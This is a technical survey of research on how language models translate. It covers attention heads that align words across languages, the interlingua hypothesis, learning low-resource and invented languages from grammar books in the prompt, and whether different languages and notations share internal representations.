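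Language models can still copy a sentence after losing heads they use to translate it, which suggests that copying has a separate mechanism. When Liu and colleagues disabled the top 30 alignment heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model copied the English source word for word, according to *Token Alignment Heads*, Paper Notes' summary of the study. Similarly, when Lasnier and colleagues removed translation heads, the model repeated the source sentence. Both results fit the two routes that Feucht and colleagues found for single words.

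The score measures where a head attends, not what information it carries over. According to Paper Notes, a score of 0.1 is enough for a head to count as an alignment head, so it may select the wrong source token nine times out of ten. The ablations show that the selected heads matter to translation, but they don't show that each one carries over the meaning of the word it attends to.

Alignment is still reliable enough to be useful in practice. Fuxa and Macháček built a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Their program selects eight alignment heads per language pair in a Gemma 4 model, which drafts a few words at a time. It accepts the draft up to the first word for which these heads attend too far past what the speaker has finished saying. With a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.76 BLEU from English into German, compared with 22.35 for the organisers'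 baseline. It scored 36.01 from English into Chinese, below the baseline's 40.85. The systems differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the heads' contribution.

In a small set of diagnostic examples, the selected heads gave only 17 percent of their attention to the source text. Most of the rest went to other parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the translation so far. The program therefore finds the strongest attention within the source, which can be informative even when it is a small share of the total.

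### Retrieving text in another language

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares copying and translating more directly. The model has to answer a question using a sentence hidden in a long document. When the document and the answer are in the same language, a head scores by attending most strongly to the token in the document that the model is writing. The paper calls these heads retrieval heads, and they are in effect copying heads for long texts. When the document is in English and the answer is in German, a head scores by attending most strongly to the corresponding English token, and the paper calls these heads retrieval-transition heads.

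In Qwen2.5-7B, the retrieval heads and retrieval-transition heads overlapped considerably, but the highest-scoring heads in each group mostly differed. The two groups shared between 0 and 6 of their top 15 heads, depending on the language, and between 25 and 30 of their top 50. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 784 heads would share about three. Of the top 50 retrieval heads, 18 were in the last three layers, while the leading retrieval-transition heads were mainly in the middle layers, from 14 to 23.

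Patel and colleagues then disabled 25 heads at a time and gave the models exam questions that required reasoning. Each question and its answer were in the same language, so the task called for no translation. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Heads disabled | English | German | Chinese | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 29.3 |
| Random | 41.7 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 25.5 |
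| Retrieval | 17.0 | 12.7 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| Retrieval-transition | 11.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 8.6 |

Removing the retrieval-transition heads did more harm on average, but less in Chinese. Heads that link words across languages therefore also matter for tasks in a single language. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing alignment heads harmed translation far more than other multilingual tasks, some of which were hardly affected. The difference may come from the tasks, since an answer that depends on many written steps has more chances to fail.

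Matching words across languages is also less certain than matching identical tokens. Patel and colleagues used another language model to decide which English token corresponded to each output token. For translation from English into Chinese, 67 percent of the matches this model proposed agreed with human annotations, and it found 89 percent of the matches the annotators had marked. Some heads may therefore have received credit for attending to the wrong word.

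### Translations in the training data

Language models can learn to translate without being trained specifically for it. The web contains bilingual notices, language lessons, subtitles and quotations followed by a translation, and a model that learns to predict such pages also learns to follow a sentence with its translation. In 2023, Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched the training data of PaLM, an earlier Google model, and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in at least 44 languages. They called this "incidental bilingualism". Small models that they trained without the bilingual text translated considerably worse, but the effect was weaker in larger models.

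Brinton and colleagues cite two later studies, *Just Go Parallel* and *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, as further evidence that such text can be important.

Liu and colleagues used alignment heads to find the training texts that matter most. As Paper Notes describes the method, they disabled a model's top 20 alignment heads and measured how much worse it became at predicting each text. A text that suffers a great deal probably contains something that the model can predict from a passage in another language. The researchers then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of data and measured translation with chrF++, a relative of BLEU that mostly compares characters:

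| Training data | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.87 |
| Without the 1.3 percent of multilingual text that scored highest | 41.33 |
| With that 1.3 percent used three times as often | 46.68 |

Performance on other multilingual tasks hardly changed. The differences of 2 to 3 points are modest, and translation still worked after the removal. But the removed share of the data was small, and the rest may still have contained many translations. The researchers also selected texts by how much the heads helped, not by whether the texts contained matched sentences, so this is only indirect evidence about parallel text.

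### The interlingua hypothesis

An interlingua is a representation of meaning that doesn't depend on any one language. A system that uses one needs two components per language, one to encode text into the interlingua and one to produce text from it. For 24 languages that makes 48 components, compared with 24 × 23 = 552 if each ordered pair of languages had its own. Designers of earlier translation networks tried to build in an interlingua, and Brinton and colleagues note that networks that shared everything across languages did worse than those with some language-specific parts. They hypothesize that large language models develop an interlingua without anyone designing it, by reusing what they have learned from reading and writing each language.

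If this is right, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles each of the two languages, and not on the particular combination. Brinton and colleagues tested this on 18 languages. For each language L they took an ability score a(L), such as the model's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions in that language, and predicted the BLEU score for translation from S to T:

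BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β₁ · a(S) + β₂ · a(T)

Brinton and colleagues then added a term for the language pair, β₃ · a(S) · a(T). With ability measured by exam questions, the share of variation explained (R²) rose from 0.739 to 0.741 for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 0.510 for Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They conclude that the pair adds little beyond the two languages individually.

But the added term is only the product of the two languages' own scores, so it contains no new information about the pair. Suppose a model has a special mechanism for Spanish and Portuguese that raises BLEU by 5 points. If Italian has the same exam score as Portuguese, the formula predicts the same result for translating Spanish into either language, with or without the added term. The term can only detect whether ability in the source language matters more when ability in the target language is high. Its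 failure to improve the prediction is therefore weak evidence against separate mechanisms.

In a second analysis, which addresses the question more directly, Brinton and colleagues modeled each BLEU score as an overall average plus one number for the source language and one for the target. This explained 93.2 percent of the variation in Llama's scores and 87.9 percent in Aya's. The remaining variation includes any advantage of particular language pairs, along with chance differences. The typical remaining error is about a quarter of the original spread for Llama (√0.068) and about a third for Aya. Pair effects could be larger than the product term suggests, but they cannot account for most of the variation.

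Even a perfect fit would not prove that the languages share a representation. If a model had a separate mechanism for each of the 552 translation directions, and learned each one as well as its data in the two languages allowed, its scores would still be predictable from the individual languages. Briakou and colleagues found that languages with more text in PaLM's training data also had more translations there, so a model's ability in a language may partly reflect how much parallel text it has seen. In Llama, average BLEU scores varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages. Brinton and colleagues suggest that writing a language may be harder for models than reading it, but acknowledge that BLEU's reliance on exact word sequences could produce the same pattern.

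### Shared heads across 56 directions

For more direct evidence, Brinton and colleagues looked for heads that carry the content of a sentence. They kept a correct translation r fixed and compared how likely the model found it after the right source sentence and after a different one:

M = ln P(r | right source) − ln P(r | wrong source)

Then they estimated how much M would change if a head's output came from the run with the wrong source. Patching every head separately would have taken too many runs, so they approximated the effect by multiplying the change in each head's output by the gradient of M, which is M's rate of change with respect to that output. Because the source sentence changes between runs, this method can find heads that carry content, which averaging over sentences would hide.

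They repeated this for all 56 ordered pairs of English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. Some pairs, such as Turkish to Hindi, did not include English, whereas every pair in the experiments of Lasnier and colleagues did. The leading heads were largely the same in every direction, and each nearly always had the same kind of effect, either helping or hindering the right translation. In Llama, these heads were in layers 13 and 14.

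A control made the source and target languages the same, so the task became copying instead of translation. Llama's strongest head had an average effect of 1.076 on translation but only 0.137 on copying. When neither of the two source sentences matched the translation, the effect was 0.204. The head therefore does more than help the model write fluently or repeat what it has read. Copying may use the token route instead of this head.

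The measurements cover only the last position before the translation begins, so they could miss heads that look up individual source words later, as the alignment heads do.

Brinton and colleagues next ablated the ten heads that most favoured the right translation into each language. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right from wrong answers to exam questions in a single language, and ablating random heads again had less effect. This supports the idea that translation reuses parts with a more general purpose.

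The results for grammar are much weaker. The test measures the model's margin, which is the difference in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. Llama's average margin was 8.64. Removing the ten translation heads lowered it by 0.092, about 1 percent, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.069. In Aya, removing random heads lowered the margin more than removing the translation heads did, by 0.045 compared with 0.026. Brinton and colleagues point out that removing the translation heads lowered the margin in all eight languages, but this is little evidence that those heads matter for grammar, because removing random heads lowered it in seven of the eight in both models.

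Removing the ten heads that most opposed the right translation had a clearer effect. It raised the grammar margin in every language, by an average of 0.179 in Llama and 0.072 in Aya, while removing random heads from the same layers slightly lowered it. Some heads therefore affect both tasks, though the changes are small compared with the margins.

### Learning from unpaired text

If a model translates through a shared representation, it should translate a language better after simply reading more of it. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a South African language that is poorly represented in most training data. They trained copies of two models on 100 million further tokens. One copy of each read ordinary text, 80 percent of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. The other read matched Xhosa and English sentences, in both directions. These are the BLEU scores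 before and after:

| Model | Direction | Before | After unpaired text | After parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya-3B | Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya-3B | English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

When translating into English, Llama improved 99 percent as much with unpaired text as with parallel text, and TinyAya improved 73 percent as much. When translating into Xhosa, Llama improved only 38 percent as much with unpaired text, while TinyAya did slightly better with unpaired text than with parallel text. All the scores for translation into Xhosa remained very low.

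The near-tie in Llama may be partly due to a weak comparison. Training on parallel text also lowered its French-to-English score from 43.27 to 38.87, whereas unpaired text lowered it only to 42.28. In a similar experiment with Thai, parallel text lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.21 to 10.31, so this training sometimes damaged the ability it was supposed to improve. Better or more varied parallel text might have outperformed unpaired text by a wider margin. The unpaired condition probably also contained more Xhosa, since about half of each matched pair was in English.

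Llama could already translate some Xhosa before the experiment, and its original training data very likely contained translations. It may therefore have already connected Xhosa to English, and the additional text may have improved its reading of Xhosa. Brinton and colleagues say that parallel text may be necessary for shared representations to form. They also expect models to combine an interlingua with other mechanisms, including some specific to translation.

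## Translating a language learned from the prompt

Llama-3.1-8B could already translate some Xhosa before Brinton and colleagues trained it further. A model has no such prior ability in a language that hardly occurs in its training data. Anything it gets right must come from the prompt or from the language's resemblance to ones it knows, so these languages show how much a model can learn from a prompt alone.

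Learning a language from the prompt could also be useful in practice. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have too little text to train a translation system, but 1,904 have a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages, according to Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*. A model that could learn from such a book in its prompt would need no further training to translate the language.

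### The Kalamang benchmark

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a Kalamang translation benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark gives the model a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with English translations. The model then has to translate new sentences in both directions.

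The original score, chrF, compares runs of one to six characters with those in a reference translation:

chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation. Even a wrong translation usually scores well above zero, because it shares some letters with the reference. A variant, chrF++, also counts words and word pairs, so it is more sensitive to word order.

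Tanzer and colleagues had to work around models' limited context. Their score for translation into Kalamang was 45.8, according to Shaw and colleagues. A linguist who did not speak Kalamang scored 57.0 with the same materials. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, reached 59.1. Shaw and colleagues later tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 without any materials and 58.2 with the grammar and the sentence pairs.

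These numbers don't establish that models had overtaken the linguist. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) summarises the same two studies as finding that models fell short of the human, so which did better may depend on the direction of translation or on the measure. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) lists other problems with the comparison. Each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences, and the linguist may have learned from some of them along the way. In the Gemini evaluation, the human translator, who was not fluent, also rated both the model's translations and their own.

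### Examples or explanations

The Kalamang grammar contains more than 1,000 translated example sentences, so a model could do well with the book and ignore everything it explains. Aycock and colleagues therefore divided the book in two. The examples and word pairs came to about 18,000 words and the explanations to about 81,000. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than 1.5 Pro, and measured chrF++ on 100 sentences:

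| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples, word list and extra sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translating into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers presented the same examples with glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or function. In *sor=at*, for instance, *sor* means "fish" and *at* marks it as the object.

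The explanations alone raised the scores, but less than a word list about a ninth as long. Aycock and colleagues attribute the improvement to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the share of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. But chrF++ depends mostly on having the right words, which weakens this evidence. A sentence with correct words and a few wrong endings scores well, so the measure may miss some of what a grammar teaches.

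Still, the choice of examples mattered. When a program picked five examples for each word of the sentence, Gemini scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang with a prompt of about 800 words, higher than with the whole book. For Guarani, a South American language that appears in models' training data, including the whole book lowered Gemini's score from 26.6 to 22.2.

Grammatical information helped Gemini more in two other tasks, which were to tell a Kalamang sentence from a copy with some of its words in the wrong order and to write glosses. The help came from a database's list of standard grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, rather than from the book's prose. Adding this list to the book's examples raised the score on the first task by up to 3 percentage points. It raised accuracy on glosses only from 45.4 to 46.1 percent, in a test of 447 words, while Gemini scored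 40.1 percent with the whole book.

### Finding the right passage and using it

A long book may not help a model translate, either because the model doesn't find the relevant passage or because it finds the passage but can't use it. Court and Elsner (2024), in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, tried to separate these failures by having four models translate 50 Southern Quechua sentences into Spanish. A program retrieved grammar passages and translations of word parts, and the researchers then corrected its selection by hand. For example, the program had split *runasimi*, the speakers' name for their language, into "people" and "mouth".

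The scores below come from BLEURT, a learned metric on which higher is better:

| Material in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Grammar passages, chosen by program | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Grammar passages, chosen by hand | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Word parts, chosen by program | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Word parts, chosen by hand | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Better retrieval clearly improved the results with word parts, so poor retrieval was part of the problem. It hardly changed the results with grammar passages, which suggests that the models couldn't make much use of them even when they were relevant. GPT-4o already knew enough Quechua that every kind of help made it worse, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model can learn a new language from the prompt. The researchers did not select example sentences by hand, so they could not compare good examples with good rules.

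Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Read it in Two Steps*. They collected 109 grammar rules of Zhuang, a language spoken in China, and matched each rule with sentences that require it. The models always received the meanings of the words. When three open models had to pick the relevant rule from the full list, the best one found it only about half the time, although the list was about 4,000 tokens long. When asked about one rule at a time, that model found the relevant rule 85 to 89 percent of the time, but it also picked some irrelevant ones.

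Zhang and colleagues then skipped the search and supplied the right rule directly. These are the average BLEU scores for translation between Zhuang and Chinese, in both directions:

| Material besides the word meanings | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5 |
| A random rule | 23.5 |
| The right rule | 45.7 |
| The right rule, written as program code | 57.9 |
| Two examples of the right rule | 60.2 |
| The right rule and two examples | 70.2 |

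Two well-chosen examples helped more than the rule they illustrate, but adding the rule to the examples still raised the score by 10 points. With the Kalamang book, by contrast, the model had to find the useful explanation among tens of thousands of words, and most sentences needed several rules at once. The two results are compatible if models can apply a simple rule but often fail to find it. Complexity also matters, since the models did about half as well on hard Zhuang rules as on easy ones.

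### Reusing an example or applying a rule

One of the Zhuang rules shows why examples may be easier to use. Adjectives come before nouns in Chinese, as in English, but after them in Zhuang. "Yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, where *henj* means "yellow". Suppose a model has to translate "yellow cloth" and the word list gives N for "cloth". If the prompt contains *byoem henj*, the model can replace *byoem* with N to get N *henj*. This is close to copying with changes, as in renaming a variable.

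If the prompt contains only the rule and the word list, the model has no phrase to adapt. It has to work out which word is the adjective and reverse the order itself. An induction head would not help, because N appears earlier only in the word list, where it is followed by its translation, not by *henj*.

Examples might help because models merely reuse parts of them, or because models infer the rule from two examples and then apply it. The advantage of examples does not show which, and these experiments did not examine attention heads. A better test uses words that appear in none of the examples, so the model can't copy the finished form.

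### Languages that no model has seen

Researchers increasingly invent a language for such tests, because a language made for an experiment has no earlier texts that could be in a model's training data. The Kalamang grammar is freely available online, so newer models may have been trained on it.

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, made theirs by enciphering French and Latin. Their cipher replaces some letters with other letters and some with pairs of letters. It disguises the words but keeps regular endings regular. GPT-4o-mini received the dictionary entries it needed, with either a grammar excerpt or only the example sentences from that excerpt. Most test words appeared in neither. Marmonier and colleagues counted mainly exact matches, with some half marks for misplaced adjectives. These are the scores in percent for translation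 into languages based on French, when the model reasoned step by step:

| What the translation requires | Examples | Grammar excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 15 | 66 |
| Plural noun and masculine adjective | 2.5 | 31 |
| Plural noun and feminine adjective | 0 | 3 |
| Verb form | 6 | 20 |
| Verb form and plural noun | 0 | 8 |

The model scored zero on all of them when it had only dictionary entries. The explanations therefore helped it form words it had never seen in use, but it could rarely combine several steps. The feminine adjectives were harder because the dictionary listed the masculine form, so the model had to derive the feminine first. The results show that a model can use explanations, but they don't establish that explanations are usually more useful than examples, because the test's design put examples at a disadvantage.

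Reasoning raised the average with grammar excerpts modestly, from 5.9 to 9.5 percent across all 14 sentence types, and made almost no difference for translation into English. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions for the French-based languages, the average rose to 62.9 percent. The model still scored between 0 and 3 percent on the Latin-based languages, which the fine-tuning did not include. Fine-tuning made it much better at applying the kinds of rule it had practised, but not at learning from a grammar in general.

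Older invented languages show how much a model can borrow from languages it knows. *ConlangBench*, by Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), covers 21 of them, including Esperanto and Klingon. Some, such as Interlingua, in which *human* means "human", take their vocabulary from natural languages, and others have made-up words. Translating into English, open models averaged 35.2 chrF++ on the first kind and 14.5 on the second. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 5.1 points on the first kind and 9.8 on the second.

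### Stronger models and larger grammars

Aycock and colleagues tested models from 2024, and stronger ones may make better use of rules. Petty and colleagues examined this with GPT-5 and several smaller models, giving them rules and a vocabulary but no example sentences. Each rule had one version for the source language and another for the target. A small set for English and Japanese looks like this:

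S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and VB for a verb. The second rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "I open the box" becomes *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The actual tests used invented words and between 25 and nearly 10,000 rules, including the rules that list the vocabulary. Since the rules generate each sentence together with its translation, a program could check the model's translations for exact matches.

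GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, which contradicts the view that models can translate only from examples. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also found that models can follow a few unfamiliar language rules from the prompt, including a translation rule. But GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It also fell as sentences got longer, though some of that decline is unavoidable when every word has to be right.

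*The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models with a fuller grammar. Liu, Chen and colleagues invented a language called Camlang, wrote a grammar book and dictionary for it, and translated common-sense questions into it. GPT-5 answered 98 percent of the questions correctly in English and 47 percent in Camlang, while the one human participant scored 87 percent in Camlang. Checks of the models' written reasoning suggested that most of their correct answers came from matching individual words, although GPT-5 applied some of the grammar. The results are preliminary, and the test measured question answering rather than translation.

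Human learners do not always have such an advantage. Shaw and colleagues had a linguist translate 102 English sentences into Kanuri, a West and Central African language, using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. The linguist scored 19.3 chrF, while GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with only the dictionary and example sentences. The books may not contain enough information to translate complex sentences.

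Additional reasoning helps with translation in general. In all 27 comparisons in *M-GATE* (2026), models scored higher on translation with it than without it. But those models relied on what they had learned of each language in training, so the result does not show that reasoning helps them learn a language from a grammar.

Most of GPT-5's errors in the tests by Petty and colleagues were simpler. It chose the wrong word from the target vocabulary, left a source word untranslated or omitted a word. Its accuracy was almost the same when the two languages had different word orders, so it could apply the rules for rearranging a sentence. With a large grammar, the model has to look up each word among thousands of similar entries and then copy an unfamiliar string exactly.

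The script mattered for the same reason. GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew, although the grammar was equally difficult. When the Hebrew script included vowel marks, GPT-5 got no sentence exactly right. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, since Unicode can encode the same marked letter in more than one way. But GPT-5 also invented words and mixed in characters from other scripts, which suggests it had trouble reproducing the words even when they were in the prompt.

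## Whether different forms of a text share one internal representation

A model might convert English, French, base64 or program code into one internal representation of the text's meaning, work on that, and then write the result in the form requested in the prompt. This representation would be an interlingua that covers more than natural languages.

### The three-stage account

On this account, a model's early layers turn tokens into a representation of meaning, the middle layers work on that representation, and the late layers turn the result back into tokens. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, borrowed the idea from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from specialised regions. They predict that in a model's middle layers, the representation of a sentence is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated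 sentence.

One argument for the three stages comes from an experiment described in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026). Ng took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and, without training it, ran a block of seven middle layers twice, with the same weights both times. The resulting model, RYS-XLarge, reached first place on a Hugging Face ranking of open models in mid-2024. Repeating a single layer did nothing, repeating too many made the model worse, and repeating early or late layers broke it. Ng reasons that a block can process its own output only if that output has roughly the same format as its input. Layers that convert from one format to another would not meet this condition.

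Ng's announcement, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, says that all the benchmarks improved, but the model card, *RYS XLarge*, lists a loss of 2.05 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The card gives an average improvement of 2.61 percent, with 17.72 percent on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The experiment suggests that the seven layers use a common format, but not that the format is independent of language. Neighbouring layers should have similar formats anyway, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

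In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which contains a more direct test of where the first stage ends. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries:

(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

As α increased from 0 to 1, the hidden state in the early layers moved smoothly from country B to country A. From about 38 percent of the way through the model onward, it stayed near country B and then switched abruptly to country A. The interpretation of the token seems to be fixed by that depth. The test used only English sentences, so it doesn't show whether other languages lead to the same interpretation.

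### Comparing hidden states

To find out whether two texts have similar representations, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of their hidden states:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two states point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

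A high cosine similarity can be misleading, because all of a model's hidden states may share a large component that has nothing to do with the text. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, although the only number that varies has opposite signs in the two states. Centring the states, which means subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. The alternative is to compare the similarity of matching texts with that of unrelated ones, without centring.

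Ng's layer experiment prompted Evan Maunder to compare a model's internal representations of one sentence in English, Mandarin and base64. Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026) cites the comparison as evidence for a language-independent middle stage. Base64 is the most demanding of the three forms because a model can represent a base64 string similarly to its English original only if it decodes some of the string while reading it, as it must when it answers an encoded question directly. But the comparison included no unrelated text, so high similarity between the three forms could come from their shared meaning or from a component common to all texts.

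Ng (2026), in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, therefore used 64 sentences, one on each of eight topics in each of eight languages. The topics included photosynthesis, soup and contract law, and the languages included English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. (The hypothesis in the title holds that the language people speak shapes how they think.) These are the mean similarities for Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 64 layers:

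| Pairs of sentences | Number of pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different content and languages | 1,568 | 0.829 |

Compared with unrelated pairs, sharing content raises the similarity by 0.073 and sharing a language raises it by 0.062, so the gap between the first two rows is only 0.011. On these averages, language matters nearly as much as content, which hardly supports Ng's statement that language identity has almost vanished in the middle layers. The gap may be larger in those layers, since an average over the whole model would include the early and late layers, where language dominates.

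These figures are probably similarities before centring, although Ng describes them as centred. Centred states add up to zero, so if the 64 states are about equally long, the similarities over all 2,016 pairs must average −1/63, or about −0.02. The means in the table give an average of 0.84. Unless a few very long states distort the result, most of each value probably comes from what all the sentences have in common.

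The layer-by-layer results support the three stages better than the averages do. Between about layers 10 and 45, sentences with the same content were more similar than sentences in the same language. When Ng also reduced each state to two numbers and plotted them, the sentences clustered by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle and by language again at the end. Three other models, with 36 to 92 layers, showed the same pattern, and in each the return to a particular language took roughly the last 15 layers.

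The topics were far apart, however, and each had only one sentence, so a state that recorded only the general topic, such as cooking, would have passed the test. To show that the middle layers represent a sentence's full meaning, the test would also need sentences that differ only slightly in meaning, such as "The cat sleeps" and "The dog sleeps", each in several languages.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger test on 5,260 Chinese news sentences with professional English translations. They placed each sentence in a fixed template and compared the hidden states at the last token. Matching sentences reached a similarity above 0.8 in the middle layers, the only layers where they were clearly more similar than sentences that did not match. The result held for two Llama models trained mostly on English, for Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, and for BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language.

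Ng concludes that languages share meaning but not grammar inside a model, because his sentences did not cluster by word order. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that languages of very different types share grammatical concepts as well. The two findings are compatible because Ng's sentences differed so much in topic that smaller similarities in grammar would not have shown up in a two-dimensional plot.

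### Code and equations

Any two languages in these tests also appear side by side in training data, so a model could have learned to match them from translations. Ng tried to avoid this by using 12 formulas, each written as an English sentence, a Python function and an equation in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics). Kinetic energy, for instance, appeared as "one half of its mass multiplied by the square of its velocity", as `0.5 * m * v ** 2` and as `\frac{1}{2} m v^2`.

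Form mattered far more for formulas than for natural languages. In the first ten layers, the centred similarity between different formulas in the same notation reached more than 0.6, while the same formula in different notations scored below −0.2. The two similarities were equal at about layer 25. Between layers 27 and 33, sharing a formula mattered slightly more than sharing a notation, but notation dominated again from layer 52. The formula's small lead in those few layers is limited evidence of a shared representation.

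Textbooks, lecture notes and documentation often print a formula next to its explanation and a program that computes it, so the models may have seen matched code and equations even though Ng argues that nobody trained them on such pairs. The web similarly contains translations that nobody collected for training. The three notations also share some symbols. Ohm's law is `V / R` in the Python version and `\frac{V}{R}` in LaTeX, so part of the similarity could come from the shared letters.

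Wu and colleagues studied code by checking which words the hidden states resembled. In Python, commas separate the items of a list, as in `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`. At 6,923 such commas, Llama-2's middle layers were closer to the English word "and" than to "or", "not" or the token that came next. The final layers then switched to the correct Python token. Similarly, before the model wrote the value of a function argument, its early and middle layers were usually closer to the argument's name, such as "end", than to the value, even though the name was usually absent from the program. They report similar trends for arithmetic.

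### Whether the shared representation is English

These results raise the question of whether the common representation is neutral or is really English. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last:

p = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies at the end, and U is the final matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

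*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7 percent of their training data and Chinese 0.13 percent. The prompts asked for a single word with an obvious answer. In one, the model had to translate the French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese after four solved examples. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle layers, and the Chinese word's probability jumped above it in the last five.

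It would be easy to conclude that the model translates the French into English and the English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the middle layers hold an abstract concept that happens to lie closer to English words than to others. A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, for the concept of a flower, for English and for Chinese, and the final matrix contains these two rows:

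| Output word | Row in the final matrix | Score for state (1, 0, 0) | Score for state (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chinese word for "flower" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The state (1, 0, 0) contains only the concept and no language, yet the lens decodes it as an English word. Once a later layer adds the number for Chinese, the Chinese word ranks first. The lens can only output vocabulary tokens, so its output cannot show that a state belongs to no language.

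The logit lens can also miss information altogether. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while a method that corrects for the work of later layers finds "spiders" at layer 21. The first half of Llama-2 may therefore already have begun to identify the word, even though Wendler and colleagues could read nothing there.

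The preference for English depends on the training data. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to ordinary Wikipedia sentences. When Llama-3 processed Chinese, its states from layer 17 until layer 31, almost the end of the model, were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. When Baichuan-2 processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. BLOOM showed no clear preference, and the tokens nearest its states were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM also represented English and Chinese translations similarly, so a model doesn't need a dominant language to develop a shared representation.

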